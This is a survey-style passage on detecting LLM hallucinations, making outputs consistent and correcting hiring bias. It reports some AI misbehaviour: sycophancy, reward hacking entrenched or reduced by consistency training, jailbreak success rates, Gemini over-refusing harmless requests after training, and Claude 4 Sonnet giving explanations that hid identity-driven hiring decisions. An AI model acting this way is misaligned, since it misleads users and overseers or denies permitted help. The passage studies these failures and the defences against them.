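The survey by Kang and colleagues includes an experiment with methods from all three levels. The table shows the AUROC results for Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model, on general knowledge (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and biographies (FactScore-Bio). Eccentricity measures how scattered the sampled answers are. SAR is a form of entropy that gives more weight to relevant words and answers. INSIDE compares the activations behind several sampled answers, and Attention Scores uses the model's attention weights. LARS is a trained detector that takes in the question, the answer and the token probabilities.

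| Method | Access | Trained on labelled data | TriviaQA | GSM8K | FactScore-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Black-box | No | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 |
| Eccentricity | Black-box | No | 0.809 | 0.703 | 0.695 |
| Semantic entropy | Gray-box | No | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| SAR | Gray-box | No | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.674 |
| LARS | Gray-box | Yes | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 |
| INSIDE | White-box | No | 0.711 | 0.689 | 0.636 |
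| Attention Scores | White-box | No | 0.523 | 0.503 | 0.644 |
| SAPLMA | White-box | Yes | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |

Access level is not the main factor in these results. The untrained white-box methods are mostly at the bottom, and Attention Scores is barely better than guessing on two of the three datasets. The two trained methods lead on TriviaQA and GSM8K, and the trained gray-box method beats the trained white-box one on every dataset.

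Training didn't help with the biographies, where asking the model for its confidence worked best. A biography contains many claims, some right and some wrong, so it is harder for all the methods. The trained detectors may also have learned patterns from short answers that don't carry over to long ones.

GPT-4o-mini is a closed model, so the white-box methods can't run on it, but the others can. On TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.852 for LARS, which uses token probabilities and a trained detector. For that model and that kind of question, an operator would gain very little from using LARS instead of stated confidence.

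Token probabilities from a single answer can still find unreliable answers better than a crude measure of agreement between sampled answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o on five sets of short-answer questions. The probability of the whole answer had a higher AUROC (0.69 to 0.82) than the share of sampled answers that matched exactly (0.67 to 0.78) on four sets, and the two tied on the fifth. However, exact matching treats "1859" and "in 1859" as different answers, which puts the black-box method at a disadvantage in this comparison.

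Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison in *OpenHalDet*. They ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, using the same prompts and answer-labelling procedure throughout. The datasets cover question answering, summaries, code and agents' use of tools. They conclude that richer access raises the best achievable performance but "does not guarantee robust gains". Which detector worked well depended on the task and the model, and the performance of stated confidence was especially variable.

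Their result on the best achievable performance probably overstates the benefit of deeper access. All of their gray-box detectors work without training, while the white-box group includes trained probes, so a white-box lead could come from the activations, the training or both. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, which compared a trained gray-box detector with a trained white-box one, the white-box advantage disappeared.

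### What labelled examples add

The effect of training is easier to see when access stays the same. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum et al., 2026) compares three gray-box detectors on three open-weight models and three question-answering datasets. The simplest uses the average, minimum or maximum token probability or log-probability, whichever did best on a validation set. LOS-Net is a neural network trained on the probabilities of the chosen token and its leading rivals at every position. GURI, the detector the paper introduces, receives the same probabilities along with the identities of the tokens they belong to.

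The tokens matter because they help show whether a model is uncertain about wording or facts. Suppose it gives "big" a probability of 0.5 and the next most likely token 0.4. The uncertainty is only about wording if that second token is "huge", but about the facts if it is "small". LOS-Net gets identical input in both cases. GURI gives every token its own fixed list of random numbers, which identifies it, and learns from labelled answers which combinations tend to go with errors.

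Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the simple score had an average AUROC of 0.60, LOS-Net 0.72 and GURI 0.79. Training on labelled answers added 12 points, and using information that the interface already supplied added another 7. On GPT-4.1, a closed model, GURI reached 0.72 and LOS-Net 0.67. That gain came from two of the datasets, and GURI did slightly worse than LOS-Net on TriviaQA.

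A detector with access to the text could also learn which topics a model often gets wrong, such as sports results, and flag answers on those topics regardless of the model's confidence. This would raise the detector's score on similar questions but give an operator little information about answers on a new subject.

Labels help much less when the detector has only agreement scores. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how much black-box agreement methods could improve. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a helper model to score how strongly each answer implied each of the others. They then trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict hallucinations from this 10 × 10 table of scores. Across three models and two datasets, the best untrained method in each setting performed almost as well as the trained network.

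This explains some of the apparent advantage of gray-box access. A trained detector can find patterns in token probabilities that a simple average misses. A table of agreement scores seems to contain little that existing formulas don't extract. But the network of Xue and colleagues used only these scores, so a black-box detector trained on the wording of the answers might do better.

### What extra computing adds

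Operators with only black-box access can find unreliable answers somewhat better by running the model more often. Wang and Zhang compared 24 black-box methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five samples for methods that needed them. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and the three datasets with open-ended questions.

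| Method | Runs of the model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then one stated confidence | One | 0.722 |
| Probabilities for several candidates | One | 0.771 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples plus the answer itself | 0.761 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Five samples plus the answer itself | 0.783 |
| Reasoning, then one stated confidence, averaged | Five | 0.808 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, averaged | Five | 0.825 |
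| SteerConf | Several, with different prompts | 0.826 |

SteerConf repeats a question with prompts that push the model to be more or less cautious, and rates an answer as more reliable if the answer and the confidence stay stable. Repeating the request for candidate probabilities gained about 5 points, and repeating the plain request gained almost 9. A single request for candidate probabilities did slightly better than semantic entropy, which uses extra samples, so the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the amount of computation.

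No method was best on every dataset and model. On HotpotQA, SteerConf was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but DiNCo did better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. For GPT-5-mini, the best method was to ask several times for the top two answers with a confidence in each, then average the confidence given to equivalent answers. On multiple-choice questions, methods designed for a fixed list of options did best. An operator who picks a method by its overall average could easily choose the wrong one for their own model.

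A second model can add information that more samples from the first can't. Xue and colleagues also sampled answers from a verifier, a separate language model, and checked whether the two models' answers agreed. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the dataset. Even a verifier weaker than the guarded model could help, presumably because the two make some different mistakes.

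The cost depends on the size of the verifier. If the operator consults it on a share p of the questions, the extra computing, relative to checking agreement with the guarded model alone, is roughly:

extra cost = p × (size of verifier) / (size of guarded model)

If a 70-billion-parameter verifier answers every question, it adds about ten times the computation that a 7-billion-parameter model uses. Xue and colleagues reduce this by consulting the verifier only when the guarded model's answers are neither very consistent nor very scattered. Keeping 95% of the gain from the verifier required sending it 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset, while keeping 70% required sending it 40% to 49%.

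The shortcut does not fix the worst weakness, which is that consistent errors go undetected. If the guarded model gives ten identical wrong answers, the first stage accepts them and the verifier never checks them. An operator worried about consistent errors would have to send at least some of the most consistent answers to the verifier too.

Another option is to train a small open model to imitate the closed one. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten answers from the closed model to each of 100 prompts. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on these answers until another network could hardly distinguish the two models' answers. To score a new answer, the operator runs it through the small model and reads that model's logits. This requires white-box access to the small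 model but only the text of that answer from the closed one.

They use logits because the softmax function throws away their overall size. Logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 20 and 19, namely 0.73 and 0.27. Cui and colleagues treat large logits as a sign that the model has more evidence. One part of their score, for the K leading tokens with positive logits αₖ, is:

EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

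This gives 0.40 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second. The full score combines this value with a measure of how evenly the evidence is spread, then averages the result over the least reliable tokens in the answer.

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On GPT-4's answers to its questions, the imitation model had an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.661 for the best black-box alternative tested. Semantic entropy had 0.496, no better than guessing. It may have done poorly because GPT-4 repeats popular misconceptions consistently.

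The same small model scored 0.778 without fine-tuning, so about four-fifths of the lead over the best alternative came from having a second model score the answer rather than from imitation.

The small model's logits were sometimes more useful than the guarded model's own. With LLaMA2-70B on TruthfulQA, a method that used the large model's logits scored 0.722, while one that used the logits of a small model imitating it scored 0.802. With Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, the large model's logits did better, at 0.752 to 0.694. So a model's internals aren't always the best place to look for its mistakes.

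### Unfamiliar data

A trained detector has to work on questions unlike those it learned from. Kang and colleagues warn that trained methods may transfer poorly to new subjects and models, and describe untrained methods as generally more robust. Their experiment doesn't test a probe such as SAPLMA on one subject after training it on another, the result an operator would most want before paying for white-box access.

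There is some direct evidence for gray-box detectors. Goldshtein and colleagues trained GURI on one model's answers and tested it on another's without further training. It beat LOS-Net, transferred in the same way, in 17 of 18 cases, with an average advantage of 12 points on HotpotQA and 14 on a version of Natural Questions that supplies background text. When they kept the model and switched between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the advantage shrank to about 4 points, so new questions seem to be a harder test than a new model. These results show that GURI transfers better than another trained detector, but not that it does as well on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones.

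*From Tokens to Semantics* reports that the leading method changed with the model, the dataset and the number of false alarms allowed. Combining several signals gives some protection against this, since a combination of methods was within 0.05 AUROC of the leader in 20 of 26 comparisons. Raising the false-alarm limit from 5% to 15% of correct answers caught many more hallucinations on some datasets but hardly any more on financial summaries or long answers. An operator would have to measure the gain on their own documents.

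### How much of the advantage comes from access

Deeper access on its own seems to add little. Among the untrained methods that Kang and colleagues ran on Llama-3 8B, using token probabilities instead of text gave a clear improvement only in mathematics, and white-box methods did worse than both. Goldshtein and colleagues found that labelled examples added about 12 points at a fixed level of access. Repeated questioning added 5 to 9 points in Wang and Zhang's experiments, and a second model added 7 to 10 in those by Xue and colleagues. These numbers come from different models and datasets, so they can't be added or ranked precisely, but the gains from labels and computing are larger and more consistent than any gain from access alone.

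Access still matters because training a detector requires a signal with useful information left to learn. An operator with token probabilities and a set of labelled answers can train a detector that probably beats untrained black-box methods on similar short questions. Probabilities and activations also reduce the computation needed, since one answer may be enough. Li, Fang and colleagues found that gathering the evidence, for example by sampling more answers, often takes up most of a detector's computation.

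The case for going from gray-box to white-box access is weaker. The only comparison between trained detectors at these two levels favoured the gray-box detector, LARS, but the margin was small and LARS also had the text of the question and answer. To settle this, someone would have to train a detector at each access level on the same labelled answers, with the same amount of compute, and test them all on subjects none had seen. Until then, a team with only API access would do better to spend money on labelled answers or a second model than on switching to an open-weight model to get its activations.

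## Consistency: making a model give the same answer to the same question

Disagreement between a model's answers helps an operator find errors, but it is a problem for anyone who needs the same answer every time. Pantha and colleagues warn that inconsistent outputs can undermine research findings and lead to conflicting interpretations.

A model can be inconsistent in three ways. It may give different answers to the same prompt. It may also change its answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, as with "When did *The Origin of Species* come out?" and "In what year did Darwin publish *The Origin of Species*?" Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, defined consistency as giving the same answer despite such rewordings, and found little of it in any model they tested. Finally, a model may change its answer because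 of something irrelevant, such as a user adding "I think it was 1869". Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to adopt its users' opinions, even mistaken ones.

A model can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another. For example, it may repeat its answer word for word when the prompt stays the same, but change it when the prompt hints at a different answer. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, therefore treats repeated runs and reworded instructions as separate dimensions.

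### Measuring agreement

A simple measure of consistency is the share of answer pairs that agree. If n answers include nₐ copies of answer a, then:

agreement = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In the earlier semantic entropy example, six of ten answers were 1859, three were 1869 and one was 1871. These ten answers form 45 pairs. Both answers are 1859 in 15 of the pairs and 1869 in 3, so the agreement is 18/45, or 40%.

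The same measure works for reworded questions, with one answer for each version. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) reports 81% agreement between pairs of answers to five paraphrases of moral dilemmas, for two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. To measure the effect of a hint, researchers pair each answer to the plain question with an answer to the version with the hint.

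An agent's consistency needs more than one measure, because two runs can reach the same result through different steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost similar amounts. Consistent outcomes don't show that an agent succeeds, since one that fails every time is also perfectly consistent in its outcomes.

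### Voting over several answers

An operator with black-box access can ask the model the same question several times and return the most common answer. Researchers call this majority voting or, confusingly, "self-consistency". Voting can also improve accuracy, because wrong answers often differ. Even if a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote if the mistakes are spread over many different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems.

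Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. Two single runs agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the operator takes a vote over 25 samples, the more likely answer wins about 85% of the time, and two such votes agree about 74% of the time, a modest gain for 25 times the computation. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that accuracy gains from voting level off early on modern models, and recommends reserving it for difficult problems.

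Voting suits short answers, because two essays almost never match and the operator would need a helper model to group them by meaning. Voting also gives little protection against hints, since a hint that changes most of the samples changes the result of the vote too.

Gray-box access makes it possible to give more weight to answers in which the model seems more confident. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven kinds of weighted voting on eight open-weight models and five benchmarks, using signals that included token log-probabilities. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so token probabilities seem to help much less with voting than with detecting errors.

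### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the most likely token every time. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same text. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts.

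All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The share of pairs that agree is 98.4% at that token but below 8% for whole texts. The most common text appeared 78 times, so no text matched more than 77 of the other 999. Queens is part of New York City, so an operator who cares only about facts could ignore this first difference.

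A model can give different answers to the same question because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeatedly multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, which counts against the common explanation that the GPU's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

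The main cause is how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from different users together in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's logits depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one ranks higher, and every later token is then generated from a different text.

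The remedy is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

*LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, have adopted this approach. But a single request that needs repeatable output forces its whole batch through the slower kernels, and in one test this cut the server's output by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes using the fast kernels for every request and checking only those that need repeatable output. *CoRun* (2026), which describes a rival method that pads batches to a fixed shape, found that checking works well when few requests need it and poorly when all do. *Vosti*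 (2026) explains that the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results must also give the kernels the same input each time.

Control of the serving software doesn't fit any of the three access levels. It doesn't require changing the weights or reading activations or gradients, but customers with ordinary API access don't have it, even if they can see log-probabilities. A company that rents hosting for an open-weight model may have a copy of all the weights but be unable to control how requests are batched. A provider could also offer repeatable output to customers who see only text. The consistency column of the grid by Pantha and colleagues has no entry for serving software, although they mention reproducible experiments as a concern in science.

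### Training on pairs of prompts

Software that makes a model's outputs repeatable can't stop the model from following a hint in the prompt. Someone who can change the weights can train the model to answer as if the hint weren't there, a method called consistency training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, compares two forms of it.

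Both start with a pair of prompts. The plain one might be "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4", and the other adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the plain prompt. Researchers then fine-tune it to give that same answer y to the hinted prompt, by minimising:

L(BCT) = −Σⱼ ln P(yⱼ | hinted prompt, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

If the model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.2 after the hint, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

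Activation consistency training (ACT) ignores the answer and compares activations while the model reads the prompt:

L(ACT) = average of ‖h(hinted) − h₀(plain)‖²

h₀ is a list of activations from the original model, and the average covers every layer and every token position in the text that both prompts end with. The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared differences. If two activations are 0.5 and −1.2 with the hint and 0.4 and −1.0 without it, the sum is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

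Irpan and colleagues treated jailbreaks as the same sort of problem, where the plain prompt is a harmful request and the other prompt is a disguised version of it. They tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives some of their results in percent.

| Measure | Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the user's wrong suggestion | Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
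| Resists the user's wrong suggestion | Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Resists the user's wrong suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Attack success rate on ClearHarm | Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Attack success rate on ClearHarm | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) | Gemma 3 27B | 97.1 | 89.4 | 100.0 |
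| Answers harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

ACT and BCT did about equally well against sycophancy in the Gemma models. On Gemini, ACT's improvement was within the margin of error. BCT stopped far more jailbreaks but also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues think that adding such requests to the training data would fix this, though they didn't test it.

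The researchers had thought ACT might work much better than BCT because it acts on the model's internal computation, but they write that they were wrong. BCT is also easier to use because it doesn't need access to activations, so a customer of a fine-tuning service could probably run it. However, the training answers should come from the model itself. When the researchers trained Gemini against sycophancy using old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With its own answers, it scored 89.1%.

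*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of BCT that does better. At every training step, the model writes its own answer to the hinted prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain prompt scores each token of that answer. On average, the three models tested chose the user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time after this training, down from 15.4%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. Each model's answers with and without the hint agreed more than 88% of the time after training.

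### Consistently wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can be consistently wrong. If a model gives one particular wrong answer half the time and the right one 30% of the time, a vote over many samples will nearly always choose the wrong one. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because the chance of a correct answer rose a great deal on a few questions.

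Reasoning at length before answering can make a model's wrong answers agree more often, which makes them more likely to outvote a right one. Althoubi applied the pair measure to wrong answers only, using the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning switched on and off. On a set of mathematics problems, reasoning raised the agreement between the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 38% to 51%. But the model also made fewer mistakes, which left fewer questions where wrong answers could outvote a right one.

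Consistency training has the same weakness, since it copies whatever the model does on the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the plain request. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained faults into open-weight models and then applied several kinds of consistency training. BCT and ACT cut reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) by 49 and 55 percentage points. In models already sycophantic, they raised sycophancy by 10 and 19 points on average, although the increase with BCT varied too much to rule out chance.

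Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency removes faults that come and go but strengthens stable ones. Sycophancy follows much the same pattern every time, while the reward hacking varied a lot. They found almost no average increase in sycophancy in models already given ordinary instruction training, so the risk of increasing it may be smaller for a finished chat assistant.

Even a model without such a fault can learn to ignore too much. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four methods, including BCT and ACT. Hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one. This makes sense, because a model can satisfy all four training goals by ignoring the hint. A user who correctly points out a mistake would then have a harder time changing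 the model's answer.

The protection also depended on where the hint was. All the training hints came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT reduced the model's tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. Putting hints in several places during BCT helped, but the model still couldn't distinguish correct hints from wrong ones. Tests of consistency training should therefore include correct hints and vary where the hints appear.

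Consistency is useful when people need to compare results. A researcher who changes a prompt and gets a different result needs to know whether the prompt made the difference. A developer can fix a fault more easily if it appears on every run. Two applicants with identical records should get the same decision. Recording the model and the prompt isn't enough for someone else to repeat the research. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size and the number and version of GPUs can significantly change a model's responses, and that in reasoning models a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

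A team that runs its own model can record all of these settings and use repeatable kernels. A team that uses a hosted model can't, but it can save every answer, run part of the job several times and publish the share of pairs of repeated answers that agree. Teams with repeatable software should also try a few rewordings, because a thousand identical outputs may all depend on an accidental choice of words in the prompt.

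## Fairness: whether bias can be corrected from outside the model

A single hiring decision rarely reveals bias, because a rejection can look reasonable even if the model would have invited the same person under another name. Economists have the same problem with human employers, so they send out fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Researchers run the same counterfactual test on language models. They submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name or pronouns, and check whether the model's answer changes.

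### Measuring a gap in selection rates

Suppose an operator runs each of 200 résumés through a screening model twice, once under a name common among White Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans.

| What the model does | Number of résumés |
|---|---|
| Invites both versions | 70 |
| Invites only the version with the White name | 6 |
| Invites only the version with the Black name | 14 |
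| Rejects both versions | 110 |

The selection rate is 76 out of 200 (38%) for the White names and 84 out of 200 (42%) for the Black names. Subtracting the second from the first gives a gap of −4 percentage points. Only the 20 résumés on which the decision changed contribute to it. McNemar's test checks whether such a gap could be chance, where b and c are the numbers of changed decisions in each direction:

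χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the result is (8 − 1)² / 20 = 2.45. This is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so the gap could easily be chance. With 2,000 résumés and the same proportions, the result would be 31.2, which is strong evidence of bias. The operator should also report how many decisions changed. If the model had favoured each group ten times, the gap would be zero even though changing the name had changed the outcome for 20 résumés.

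*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this test on 14 models with about 24,000 pairs each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. The evidence that the direction has reversed is thin because only one model dates from 2023, but the results for newer models are fairly consistent.

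Some of this bias seems to come from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after such training. The training increased the advantage of female and Black candidates roughly fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. On average, models with this training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical non-disabled ones.

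The direction of bias can also depend on the operator's request. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026) asked five older models to estimate a salary for each candidate. The average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men in every model. Part of the gap came from wording, because the male versions had adjectives such as "decisive" where the female ones had "empathetic". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. An operator who tested only invitations could conclude that models favour women and miss a bias against them in salary estimates.

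### Remedies at each level of access

With black-box access, an operator can add an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. They can also ask the model to reason before it answers, or to check its answer for bias and revise it. Output review can catch a stereotype in a single answer, but to check a hiring decision for bias, a reviewer also needs the model's decision on a paired résumé that differs only in the applicant's demographic details.

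Deleting the name from a résumé before the model receives it stops the name from having any effect, but other clues remain. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that contained subtle social and cultural cues, and still found disparities between groups. Asking the models for a rationale slightly increased the average disparity.

Gray-box remedies adjust token probabilities before the software picks a token. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 0.5 above the logit for "no" under one name and 0.1 below it under the other. If those are the only two options, the probabilities of "yes" are 62% and 48%, so software that always picks the more likely token invites one candidate and rejects the other. Averaging the two differences, 0.5 and −0.1, gives 0.2, which makes the probability of "yes" 55% for both.

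For longer texts, tools such as DExperts and GeDi adjust the choice of each token and need access to the logits. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes guiding the wording with a separate reward model, which requires neither logits nor weights. An operator may therefore be able to intervene during generation without gray-box access.

White-box remedies change the weights or activations. In counterfactual data augmentation, developers add copies of training sentences with identity terms swapped, so that "she is an engineer" appears as often as "he is an engineer". They can also fine-tune a model on fair answers, or on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the fair one. Developers can also fine-tune a copy of the model to be biased, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

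Researchers can also edit the activations while the model runs. As in steering, they start from the difference between two sets of average activations, here for texts about two groups of people. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction, u, that tracks group membership. The projection ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far a list of activations v points in that direction. It is the sum of the products of matching entries. The edit moves the projection to a neutral value b, halfway between the two groups' averages:

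v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose a candidate's activation vector is v = (2, 1), the direction to correct is u = (0.6, 0.8), and the target projection is b = 0.5. The projection of v onto u is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which is 1.5 too high. Subtracting 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.1, −0.2), whose projection is 0.5. Correcting every candidate this way gives them all the same projection, whereas steering with a fixed vector would add the same amount for everyone and leave the difference between the groups in place.

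### Prompts and edits in the same hiring test

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such an edit works where instructions fail. They asked eight models whether to interview a candidate, using materials that included 111 real IT résumés, and varied the names and pronouns. Four models were open-weight (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). The other four were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring, and the main results are averages over the four instructions.

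In a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gap between Black and White candidates to about 2 points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral's gap grew from 2 to 11 points, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 6 to 9 points. These gaps favoured Black candidates. There were also gaps in favour of women, which were generally smaller. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the commercial models for brief reasoning removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

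Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed when the candidate's identity changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted "Tamika Williams" and called her government experience transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same record, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would have had little reason to object.

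To make the edit, Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions using a separate set of synthetic examples, then applied the formula at every layer and token position in the four open-weight models. The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. The edit also worked when the clue to race was a college, such as Morehouse, which has mostly Black students. The table shows the edit's effect on scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and on the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

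| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Gemma-3 12B lost the most general knowledge and also became much more lenient, with its acceptance rate rising by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias. But raising one group to the level of another lifts the overall rate by only half the gap between them, and the largest average gap they report is 12 points, so some of the rise probably has another cause. An employer using this model would interview about a quarter more people after the edit, so acceptance rates are worth checking as well as gaps.

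The anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompt during the edit, so the experiment compares instructions alone with instructions plus an edit. It doesn't show how well the edit works by itself or how it compares with fine-tuning. The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the tests covered only Black and White candidates and men and women. Customers of the commercial models couldn't have used the edit because they have no access to the activations.

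### Results from other tasks

No published work appears to replicate this edit on newer models, and related experiments have had mixed results. Karvonen and Marks mention earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, whose edit roughly halved racial bias in two small models but transferred poorly to other prompt templates. In a November 2026 paper, *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, steering vectors for race reduced bias in seven of eight combinations of vector and dataset, including when the vector came from a different task. The paper suggests that other features closely correlated with race caused the one failure, on the COMPAS dataset.

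The clearest contrary result comes from medicine. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. In Gemma-2 2B, one feature responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they asked the model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes cut this to 64%, and switching off the feature cut it to 46%.

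On more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes, the instruction did better. It reduced the difference between Black and White patients in four of five tests, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse. Switching off race features had no effect in three tests and only a slight effect in the other two. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complicated notes, information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts. Their method also differed from that of Karvonen and Marks, who shifted whole directions at every layer of larger models, so it's hard to tell whether the task or the method explains the different results.

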